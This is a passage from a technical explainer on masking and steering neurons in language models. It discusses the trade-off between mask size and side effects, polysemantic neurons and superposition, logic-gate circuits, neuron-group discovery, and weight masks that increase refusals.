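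The largest fall, an average of 93%, also suggests that the models lost more than medical knowledge. A model that knew no medicine could still guess about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models started with average accuracies of 72% and 80% on the classification and multiple-choice tests, so dropping to the level of guessing on four-option questions would be a relative fall of less than 70%. Performance can fall further on some of the other tests, which require written answers, but a 93% average fall probably means the models had stopped giving usable answers. Testing the models on law or history at each mask size would show whether the smaller masks did the same kind of damage to a lesser degree.

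### Personality traits at five mask sizes

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the trade-off in *DPN-LE*. They changed the style of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They varied the mask size within one method and scored the text on both the trait and fluency.

For each trait, they gave the model 1,000 questions along with descriptions of people high in the trait, and the same number with descriptions of people low in it. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and calculated

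s_i = average h_i on high-trait prompts − average h_i on low-trait prompts

d_i = s_i / (pooled standard deviation of h_i)

The mask includes neuron i if |d_i| is above 0.8 and |s_i| is among the largest. While the model generates its answer, the intervention replaces h_i with h_i + γs_i to strengthen the trait, or with h_i − γs_i to weaken it, where γ sets the size of the change. Zheng and colleagues intervened in layers 12 to 31, where the activations for high-trait and low-trait prompts form separate clusters.

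GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 for the trait and for fluency. The table gives the averages over the five traits with γ fixed at 1.

| Share of neurons per layer | Approximate neurons per layer | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 72 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 143 | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | 287 | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | 430 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Enlarging the mask from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the trait score by 1.04 and lowers fluency by 0.57. Enlarging it from 0.5% to 3% raises the trait score by only 0.09 and lowers fluency by another 1.55. This fits the argument's prediction that the trait score levels off while fluency keeps falling.

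The effect of mask size varies widely between traits, which the averages don't show. For extraversion, growing the mask from 0.5% to 3% made both scores worse, lowering the trait score from 8.39 to 7.22 and fluency from 9.20 to 5.16. For agreeableness, the same change raised the trait score from 8.28 to 9.00 and lowered fluency only from 9.76 to 9.42, so a researcher might reasonably choose the larger mask for that trait.

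The comparison is confounded because, at the same γ, a larger mask also makes a larger total change to the activations. Increasing strength alone can reduce fluency. With the mask fixed at 0.5%, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 lowered fluency from 9.33 to 5.42. A fairer comparison uses a different γ for each mask so that they have similar fluency. The 0.5% mask at γ = 1.2 has a fluency of 8.17, close to the 8.13 of the 2% mask at γ = 1, and its trait score is higher, at 8.85 against 8.63. The smaller mask therefore keeps a modest average advantage after adjusting for strength. For agreeableness it has no clear advantage, as the 2% mask scores 0.13 higher on the trait and 0.05 lower on fluency.

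Fluency is also a narrow measure of side effects, since a fluent answer can still contain bad arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Before any intervention, the model scored 75.4% on GSM8K and 66.4% on TriviaQA. They compared their 0.5% masks with NPTI, an earlier method that changes about 15 times as many neurons. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, when each method strengthens or weakens a trait.

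| Method | Neurons changed | GSM8K, trait strengthened | GSM8K, trait weakened | TriviaQA, trait strengthened | TriviaQA, trait weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | about 21,000–22,000 | −16.0 | −40.8 | −5.1 | −6.5 |
| DPN-LE | about 1,400 | −10.3 | −5.1 | −6.2 | −8.2 |

The count for DPN-LE combines two groups, one averaging 711 neurons that respond to the high end of a trait and one averaging 713 that respond to the low end. Zheng and colleagues list the groups separately and report 96.7% fewer neurons than NPTI. But their formula changes both groups in every intervention, so the reduction is closer to 93% if NPTI's counts include every neuron it changes.

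The smaller masks did much less damage to mathematics, especially when weakening a trait, but slightly more to factual recall. A variant that pushes neurons less when d_i is smaller reduced the TriviaQA losses to 4.0 and 5.9 points, a little below NPTI's. These results cannot be attributed to mask size alone, because the two methods also differ in how they choose neurons and how strongly they change them.

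NPTI also did better on the personality test, with an average trait score of 9.43 and a fluency of 9.86, compared with 9.11 and 9.08 for DPN-LE. Zheng and colleagues took NPTI's scores from the earlier paper, so the conditions may not match exactly. DPN-LE's 9.11 appears to come from strengths tuned to each trait, ranging from 0.8 to 1.5. The mathematics and recall tests used 0.8 throughout, a strength that gave an average trait score of only 8.02 in the experiment on γ. The claim that DPN-LE nearly matches NPTI on personality while protecting other abilities therefore combines results from different settings. The results across the five mask sizes are better evidence because the selection method stays the same.

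### Uses outside the target

Neurons with only one use are also hard to find for personality traits. In layer 12, an average of 29% of the neurons had d_i above 0.8 or below −0.8 for a given trait, and for openness the figure was 40%. Such large shares leave little room for each trait to have its own neurons. Some of the differences may also come from the wording of the descriptions, which changes with the trait. The worked example has exactly 20 target neurons that are clearly separate from the rest, but for personality the division depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

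Ernst and colleagues found a similar overlap when they steered Gemma 2 9B towards many concepts in open-ended writing. They examined 150 concepts on which steering had worked well, each with a set of 256 units. The concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to subjects such as science, yet 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. On average, then, at least a quarter of the units in each set also appeared in most of the other sets. Steering may require changing these shared units, but they are not specific to any one concept.

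### A mask of one neuron

If smaller masks are more specific, a single neuron should be the most specific mask. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tested a single-neuron intervention meant to make a fictional chat character sound more guarded. They used Qwen3.5-4B, which has 294,912 MLP neurons. To find a candidate, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and compared the neurons' activations on the two sets of replies, weighting each neuron by how much it can add to the residual stream. They chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

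The intervention adds a constant to the neuron's activation at every token:

ĥ_i = h_i + dose × m / ‖v_i‖

Here m is the typical length of the residual-stream vectors after that layer, and ‖v_i‖ is the length of the neuron's output weight vector. A dose of 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical residual-stream vector, which is a large change from one neuron.

Three language models rated how distant the replies sounded, from 1 to 5. The averages were between 1.08 and 1.17 without the intervention, and between 2.58 and 2.96 with a dose of 0.3. The same dose applied to three random neurons in the layer gave averages between 1.17 and 2.00. The chosen neuron had a larger effect than the random ones, although some of the random neurons also made the character more distant.

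The effect did not cover every reply, and at a dose of 0.3 the character still greeted news of a job with excitement. The intervention also had side effects. When asked for 9 times 6, the character answered correctly in all three trials without the intervention, but in only one of three at a dose of 0.3. In the other two it avoided the question, once by asking who cares about maths. With random neurons it answered correctly in eight of nine trials. These samples are tiny, but coherence ratings also fell, from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. On ordinary requests without the character prompt, a dose of 0.3 barely changed how well the model completed the task.

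Chawla and Dhiman also tried four single-neuron recipes from a public catalogue, and none produced the guarded style. One neuron meant to create a romantic partner mostly inserted words such as "partner", and another produced repetitive, incoherent text. A one-neuron mask can therefore be unspecific, especially when the change is large. The worked example ignores this because it gives every masked neuron the same fixed penalty.

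Arora and colleagues had more success with one neuron on a narrower task, their questions about state capitals. Scaling a neuron in layer 23 that appeared to promote capitals could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 questions. This is considerable coverage for one neuron, but it is incomplete. For the question about Dallas alone, their method found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the answer.

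### When the trade-off disappears

If a mask is too small to contain all the strongest candidates, enlarging it can improve coverage with little or no loss of specificity. In the worked example, if the 15 target neurons in the top 20 ranked first, enlarging the mask from 5 neurons to 15 would triple the on-target drop from 20 points to 60 and keep the ratio at 40. Similarly, in the personality results, the 0.5% mask at γ = 0.8 scores 0.47 higher on the trait than the 0.1% mask at γ = 1 (8.02 versus 7.55) and only 0.05 lower on fluency (9.85 versus 9.90).

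A larger mask can be more specific when neurons are redundant, because the behaviour may persist until the mask contains all of them. If any one of the 20 target neurons could sustain the target behaviour alone, masking the top 20 would remove 2 points elsewhere and none from the target, while masking the top 100 would remove all 80 of the target's points.

The trade-off also depends on how much each added neuron affects behavior outside the target. The mask can grow without more side effects if the added neurons have no use outside the target, or if the intervention changes them only on inputs where the target appears. There is also no trade-off when the ranking is no better than chance, because target neurons are then equally rare throughout the list. With 20 target neurons among the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B, a random mask of any size would have almost no specificity, because its expected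 on-target drop would be about 0.0017 points for every point lost elsewhere.

Larger sets can also do better when the strength of the intervention is tuned. Ernst and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark for steering open-ended answers towards a concept. A language model grades each answer for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and a zero on any of these makes the total score zero. With strengths tuned on separate instructions, sets of 1,024 units did as well as sets two to three times larger, while the smallest sets did worse. Because the score penalises answers that ignore the instruction or lose fluency, this result means that the smallest set did not give the best balance between expressing the concept and preserving the rest of the answer. A larger set may allow a smaller change to each unit. AxBench does not test whether abilities such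 as arithmetic survive the intervention.

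## Neurons that do more than one job

A better ranking or a smaller mask cannot help if the target shares its neurons with something else. Silencing neuron i removes its contribution, h_i v_i, on every input where h_i is not zero. If the neuron matters for both French and chemistry, even a mask containing only that neuron affects both.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Silencing it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools might also make the model less likely to name John as the Gospel's author. The same intervention would look much more specific if its target were the word "John".

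Sharing limits larger masks too. Let a_i be the on-target drop from silencing neuron i alone and b_i the off-target drop, with both above zero. If effects add up, a mask of k neurons satisfies

(a_1 + … + a_k) / (b_1 + … + b_k) ≤ the largest a_i / b_i in the mask

When neurons' effects are additive, a mask's ratio of target effect to side effect cannot exceed that of the best single neuron. If silencing that neuron changes the target by four points for every point lost elsewhere, no mask can have a ratio above 4. A mask can exceed this limit only when effects are not additive, for example when silencing two neurons affects the target only if both are silenced together.

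### Overlapping features

The superposition hypothesis attributes shared neurons to features whose directions overlap. A direction here is a pattern of activation across several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to represent three features, A, B and C, in this way. In each pair below, the first number is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is the activation of neuron 2 when the feature is present:

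A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the two products and treats a negative total as zero. When B is present, the total for B is (−0.5)² + 0.87², or 1. The totals for A and C are both −0.5, so they become zero. The model can therefore tell the three features apart as long as they appear one at a time.

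The table shows what happens to the readings when a researcher silences one of the neurons.

| Feature present | Neuron silenced | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Neuron 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A | Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Silencing neuron 1 erases A and weakens B and C by a quarter. Silencing neuron 2 leaves A intact but weakens B and C by three quarters. It also makes B and C impossible to tell apart, because when either one is present, the readings for both are now the same.

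No mask removes only B. Silencing neuron 1 damages A more than B, silencing neuron 2 damages B and C equally, and silencing both erases everything. Removing B's direction from the activations works better because it brings the reading of B to zero. However, A and C still lose a quarter of their strength because their directions overlap with B's. A method that targets features instead of neurons can therefore be more precise and still have side effects.

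Overlap distorts readings even without an intervention. If B and C appear together, the activations add up to (−1, 0) and both readings fall to 0.5. This interference matters less when features rarely occur together. Small networks trained on artificial data learn overlapping directions when the features are rare enough. The features in those experiments are numbers without meanings, so meaning cannot explain why two of them share a neuron. The experiments show that training can produce superposition, but they don't measure how much of it a large language model contains.

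### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and there are enough neurons for both. But each neuron contributes to both features, so silencing either neuron halves both readings.

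The damage from a neuron mask looks much the same as under superposition. But unlike under superposition, removing one feature's direction leaves the other feature fully intact, because the two directions do not overlap.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. If A, B and C were poodles, spaniels and terriers, the two neurons would respond only to dogs, so they would not be polysemantic, because the breeds are related concepts. Superposition could also exist in the residual stream, whose entries are not neurons.

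A neuron may also look polysemantic because the researcher doesn't recognise what its inputs have in common. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy. Someone who had not studied thermodynamics would see it rise when a system warms up and when two gases mix, and might conclude that it represents two unrelated things.

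### The case for one main job

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers made this mistake on a large scale. He works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire and helped write the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known. The paper's most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK reports, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

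His retraining experiments are stronger evidence than his reinterpretation of a single neuron. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The model's size and training data stayed the same, so if a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, these changes should not have removed it.

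Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found broader neurons in the smaller versions, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, the smaller versions would be expected to mix more unrelated concepts because they have less space. The experiments are good evidence against superposition as the cause of the mess in this image model. However, they depend on his judgement of which neurons are interpretable, and they don't settle the question for language models.

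Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to neighbouring cases during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he describes another neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and says he found "pr" words when he decoded the addresses.

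His main evidence about language models in general is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

"Pole" appears to mean the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. A neuron adds v_i when h_i is positive and subtracts it when h_i is negative, so the two ends push the model's predictions in opposite directions. For instance, Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron promotes "John" when its value is negative. The two ends can also respond to different inputs.

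Silencing a neuron removes both its poles, so the share of poles with one main job overstates the share of neurons with one job. If the 90% applied to each pole independently, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and some of those neurons would still have two different jobs. To remove only the job at the positive pole, a researcher would have to leave the neuron's negative values unchanged.

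Cammarata also warns against reading the percentages too precisely, since they depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and on steam engines. Whether these count as part of one job or as extra jobs is a matter of definition, but silencing the neuron could affect them either way.

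Comparisons with older estimates need similar care. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The review on thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference. But the tools have changed and the standard may have too, so the increase does not measure how much simpler the neurons are than researchers thought.

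### Tests that go beyond labels

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, relies less on naming a common theme for each neuron. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these networks on every run raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

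This result shows that most of a neuron's influence comes from the inputs on which it is strongly active, which makes it more reasonable to describe the neuron by those inputs. It does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that is weakly active in one passage may be strongly active in the next, and a fixed mask would silence it in both.

Tigges and colleagues then traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest. Others had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". Their examples include a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. Silencing such a neuron to remove knowledge of Colorado might cause no visible damage on a general test but still affect a few passages about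 tornadoes.

They also tested how well written descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's value token by token where activation was high. Substituting these estimates for the silenced neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

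These are strong results for short descriptions, but they don't rule out side effects that a researcher would not foresee. If half of the test passages activate the neuron, a description with 95% accuracy could still miss up to one in ten of those passages. The 27% of repairable damage that remained could come from jobs missing from the description or from poor estimates of how active the neuron is.

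Shone and Dunlap asked a narrower question: whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their "John" example, hacking and scripture have little in common but call for the same word. Together, these findings suggest that a neuron's output can be simple even when its inputs look mixed.

When a neuron has a simple output, the effect of silencing it on a given input is easier to predict, but that effect can still appear in many subjects. Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons can explain a behaviour about as well as small sets of SAE features, but the size of a set also doesn't show what else its neurons do.

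### How loose the standard is

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. They disagree partly about how to count grouped meanings. In another passage quoted on thezvi, Cammarata recommends assuming that when a neuron has two or three meanings, the network treats them as similar. Under that rule, a researcher could call almost any mix of meanings a single job by finding some link between them.

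A link is more convincing if it predicts responses to inputs that nobody used to find it. "V shape" does reasonably well by this standard. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, so the description excludes some animals and includes some objects. The tests by Tigges and colleagues apply the same idea to language-model neurons and support Cammarata's position better than the 90% estimate does.

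Nanda also objects that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but can't guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times article, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but ordinary masks have the same problem. A neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are active, and a researcher who tests it on a sample of inputs may never see the combination that matters. A larger sample makes rare uses easier to find, but it can't rule out that some remain undiscovered.

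### Where side effects should appear

If superposition causes most sharing, a neuron's side effects should fall on subjects with no visible connection to the target, so a researcher would need a broad sample of text to find them. If Cammarata is right, most side effects should fall on other cases of the same pattern, so someone who silences the "diy" neuron would know to test "do it yourself" and words containing "iy".

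A neuron with only one job can still be unspecific for a researcher's target. For example, a researcher may want to remove the subject of cats, but the neuron detects a shape that cats share with cars. Changing it would then also affect how the model handles cars, and this is a side effect even if it is predictable. If larger language models have narrower neurons, as Cammarata found in his image models, the same target should be easier to isolate in a larger model. Tests of masks on small models might then overstate the side effects in large ones.

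Researchers could compare the two explanations by silencing a neuron, collecting the texts outside the target on which the model's predictions change most, and asking a judge whether those texts fit the neuron's description. The judge would also see texts affected by other neurons, without being told which were which. If recursive generalisation explains most sharing, the judge should match texts to descriptions well above chance. If superposition explains most of it, many of the most affected texts should fit the description no better than texts affected by other neurons.

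Such a test must include texts on which the neuron is weakly active, which many descriptions ignore. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, collects the texts that produce a neuron's largest values, groups them by meaning and writes an explanation for each group. This can reveal several jobs that a single label would combine, but it misses any job that never produces a large value.

Whether weak activations matter depends on how damage grows with the size of the change. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on one token in 1,000 and 0.1 on half of all tokens. The table compares the average damage from silencing it under two assumptions about this growth.

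| Damage is proportional to | Strong uses | Weak uses | Share from weak uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 0.005 | 0.05 | 91% |
| The square of the activation | 0.025 | 0.005 | 17% |

For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a few strong activations can outweigh many weak ones. The small loss increase that Tigges and colleagues measured also suggests that weak activations matter little on average. But if the model depends on the neuron's weak activations in one kind of text, silencing the neuron could do real damage there while barely changing the overall loss. A description of the neuron's strong activations would not reveal this dependence.

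### Separating the parts of one neuron

If a neuron has several jobs, researchers can try to remove one of them and leave the rest. The algebra of the gated MLP makes this possible. Suppose the output vector v_i is the sum of two parts, p and q. Then

h_i v_i = h_i p + h_i q

and subtracting p from column i of W_down removes the first term without changing the second. The neuron stays active but no longer pushes the model's predictions in the direction of p.

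The same approach works on the input side. Let g be the neuron's row of W_gate, and let its row of W_up be the sum of two parts, s and t. The neuron's value is then

h_i = act(g·x)(s·x) + act(g·x)(t·x)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Removing s deletes the first term exactly. The gate row does not split so neatly, because act is nonlinear and the value for a sum of two parts is not the sum of their separate values.

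A vector can be split in infinitely many ways, so it is hard to find parts that correspond to real jobs. One technique compares a candidate direction with every token in the model's vocabulary and calculates the kurtosis of the scores, which should be high if the direction stands for a narrow concept that involves only a few tokens. The technique rotates the neuron's weight vector to search for directions with high kurtosis. It needs only the model's weights, so it does not depend on which texts a researcher collected, and it can find a job whose activations are always weak.

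Early tests on small open models suggest that removing one such direction can disable one of a neuron's responses while preserving others. However, the guide is biased towards jobs that are easy to express in a few words, and a neuron that helps with sentence structure or tracks position may not have such a direction. Removing p also weakens every use that depends on p. Splitting the output of the "John" neuron would not separate the password tool from the Gospel author, because both uses depend on the same word. A researcher would have to separate them on the input side, if the neuron's weights allow it.

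## Concepts carried by many neurons

A concept can depend on many neurons, each of which may also serve other concepts. Masking only some of those neurons may weaken the concept, remove it completely or leave it unchanged, depending on how the neurons combine.

### Adding, replacing and depending

In the simplest case, each neuron adds a part of the target, so silencing half of them removes about half of it. Other neurons can replace one another, so the target survives until too few remain. In a chain, each neuron uses the output of an earlier one, so silencing any one of them breaks the result. In the earlier questions about state capitals, for example, silencing the neurons that identify the state could prevent the model from naming the capital.

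Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar cases as logic gates. Suppose a component B receives signals from A_1 and A_2:

- In an ADDER gate, B = A_1 + A_2, so losing either signal weakens B.
- In an OR gate, B is active if at least one of the signals is present.
- In an AND gate, B is active only if both signals are present.

A chain behaves like an AND gate because it needs all its members, although they act one after another.

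These differences change the earlier worked example, in which 20 neurons carry the target. The top-20 mask contains 15 of them, and the top-100 mask contains all 20. The table assumes that the top-ranked neuron is one of the 20.

| Mask | Off-target drop | On-target drop if the carriers add up | On-target drop if any five carriers are enough | On-target drop if the carriers form a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
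| Top neuron | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Top 20 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Top 100 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If any five carriers are enough to sustain the target, the top-20 mask has no effect on it, because it leaves exactly five active. A researcher who tested only this mask might blame the selector, even though 15 of its 20 choices were correct. The top-100 mask removes the whole target but is larger than necessary, because the target disappears once the mask contains a sixteenth carrier. If the last five carriers are scattered at random among the next 80 ranks, the first appears at about rank 34 on average. A mask of 34 neurons would remove all 80 points while lowering performance elsewhere by only 3.4, so sizes between 20 and 100 are worth testing.

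When a chain of neurons carries a concept, masking any one of them removes the concept, so the best one to mask is the neuron with the fewest other uses.

Chen and colleagues show that preserving a behaviour with as few components as possible requires keeping every input to the ADDER and AND gates but only one input to each OR gate. Removing the behaviour requires ablating every input to the ADDER and OR gates but only one input to each AND gate. The smallest set that reproduces a behaviour can therefore be a poor mask for removing it, because it leaves out the other inputs to the OR gates, which can substitute for the ones it includes.

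Chen and colleagues looked for the three gates in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences in which the model has to name the right person. In one search, they replaced signals in a normal run with signals from a run on an altered sentence and checked whether the output got worse. In the other, they put normal signals into the altered run and checked whether the output recovered. Removing one input to an OR gate does no damage, but restoring one brings the output back. They therefore labelled a connection OR if only the recovery search found it, AND if only the damage search found it, and ADDER if both did.

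They then removed one or two connections into the same component. With AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. With OR gates, removing one did almost no damage, and with ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is partly guaranteed by the labels, since the damage search had already missed those connections. The experiment removed connections between components larger than neurons, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't show how common each pattern is among neurons.

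A selector that silences one neuron at a time gives every replaceable neuron a score near zero. Gradients have the same problem. If the output is the smaller of 1 and A_1 + A_2, and both signals equal 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a gradient-based damage search finds none of the inputs to an OR gate. A search that removes connections one by one usually keeps one input, and which one it keeps depends on the order of the tests.

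### A search for groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues developed a way to find neurons that work together without first choosing a behaviour. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in four steps:

1. They took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, along with a smaller collection aimed at behaviours that small sets of neurons were known to support. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by |h_i × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h_i|, where ŷ is the model's top prediction. This estimates how much the neuron influences that prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
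2. They built a graph that connects two neurons if both appear on the lists for at least five prompts, and if this happens much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The count had to exceed the expected number by at least eight standard deviations. Without this condition, neurons that appear on many lists would be connected to almost everything.
3. They used the Leiden algorithm, which divides a graph into densely connected groups, at six settings from coarse to fine. They removed 17 always-on neurons and kept groups of up to 128.
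4. They tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using the measures of necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity described earlier. A group could pass in all the layers it spans or only in some of them.

The search produced thousands of groups. One group of nine neurons, spread across nine layers, helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". When Shilov and colleagues silenced these neurons, the model's top continuation of "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" changed from "are" to "is". Another group, with eight neurons, supports addition, and a third, with seven, copies names from earlier in the prompt.

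The six "an" neurons described earlier are another such group. Silencing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average; the mean original probability was 0.57. But it had almost no effect on some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". Other parts of the model can probably complete such expressions, so the mask's input coverage is incomplete.

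The search found this group even though its members can largely replace one another. Ranking neurons within each layer probably helped, because a replaceable neuron may have a small gradient and still be among the top five in its layer, particularly when its substitutes are in other layers.

### Taking a group apart

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues chose 100 prompts on which the group passed their tests. They silenced all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then tried all 64 combinations of the six.

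| Members silenced | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when the other five are silenced, but silencing it alone changes almost nothing. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can compensate for its loss, and together they keep the divergence at about 0.2. Ranking the six neurons by the damage from silencing each one would therefore make them all look unimportant.

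Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The neurons may simply add up, with the apparent redundancy coming from the way the model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose each neuron adds 2 to the logit of a vowel word relative to a consonant word, and the two words are equally likely without the group. Considering only these two words, the probability of the vowel word with n active neurons is

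p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2n))

The probability is 99.999% with six neurons, 99.995% with five, 98% with two, 88% with one and 50% with none. Each neuron contributes equally to the logit, but removing the first few barely changes the probability. Researchers can distinguish this case from true replacement by measuring logits as well as probabilities. In both cases, a mask must contain several of the neurons to remove the behaviour.

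The table describes a model in which the other MLP neurons in these layers are already silent. In the intact model, those neurons might compensate for some of the loss, so silencing two or three members could do less damage than the table suggests.

In the copying group, silencing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The group spans layers 23 to 27, so this neuron may be the first step in a chain that the later members depend on. But every neuron in a chain would be critical, and the same result could occur if this neuron had a strong effect and the other six had weak ones. Under either explanation, this neuron is an obvious first candidate for someone who wants to stop the copying.

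### How much the groups explain

The prediction coverage of 10.3% reported earlier requires a group to account for only one layer's contribution. Coverage falls to 8.7% if the group must account for at least four layers and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of no more than 16 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 6.7% of prompts.

The random baseline of 3% comes from a separate experiment with one million prompts. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, while preserving the size of each group and the number of times each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. The grouping therefore matters, but random combinations of influential neurons still explained nearly a third as many prompts as the real groups.

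Small groups could explain more than the 10.3%, because the search can miss a group if its behaviour is rare in the data or if the score gives its neurons low ranks. In the smaller experiment, scoring neurons by the gradient alone lowered the share of explained prompts from 9.94% to 6.31%, and scoring them by the activation alone lowered it to 2.72%. The Leiden algorithm also assigns each neuron to only one group at each setting, which can break up groups that share members.

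The search is also limited because it looks only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons might read the numbers at earlier positions and others might add them at the end, but the search can't connect the two. The remaining 90% of prompts therefore include both behaviours that the search missed and behaviours that need more than 128 neurons.

### Two masks for one behaviour

Eswar and colleagues found that very different masks can produce the same behaviour. They zeroed weight rows to make models refuse harmful requests, choosing the rows with two attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to an output. The methods were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which, like Le and Li's method, works backwards from the output.

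They compared the top 1% of rows from each method using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of rows in both sets by the number in either. The index was between 3% and 6% for every model and type of harm, compared with 0.5% for a random set. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share 2J / (1 + J) of their rows, so the two methods shared only about 6% to 11% of their chosen rows.

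In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised refusal of requests involving hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. Many masks can install refusal, but the choice of rows still matters. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed as many random rows in each layer as the LRP mask contains, the model refused about 27% of the hate requests and 26% of the crime requests.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a "redundant subspace". This kind of redundancy differs from having neurons that can replace one another. If either set of rows could sustain the model's willingness to comply, zeroing only one set wouldn't make the model start refusing. Each mask does so on its own, which suggests that the two masks remove different parts of a total, or different steps in a process, that the model needs in order to comply. The few rows shared by both masks may instead cause most of the effect, which could be tested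 by zeroing only those rows.

The overlap figures also cover only the top 1% of rows, but the masks that worked best varied in size. Those for hate and crime contained 1% to 2% of the rows, while some for medical and legal requests contained 10%. Larger masks share more rows by chance, so the masks in use may overlap more than the top 1% of rows do.

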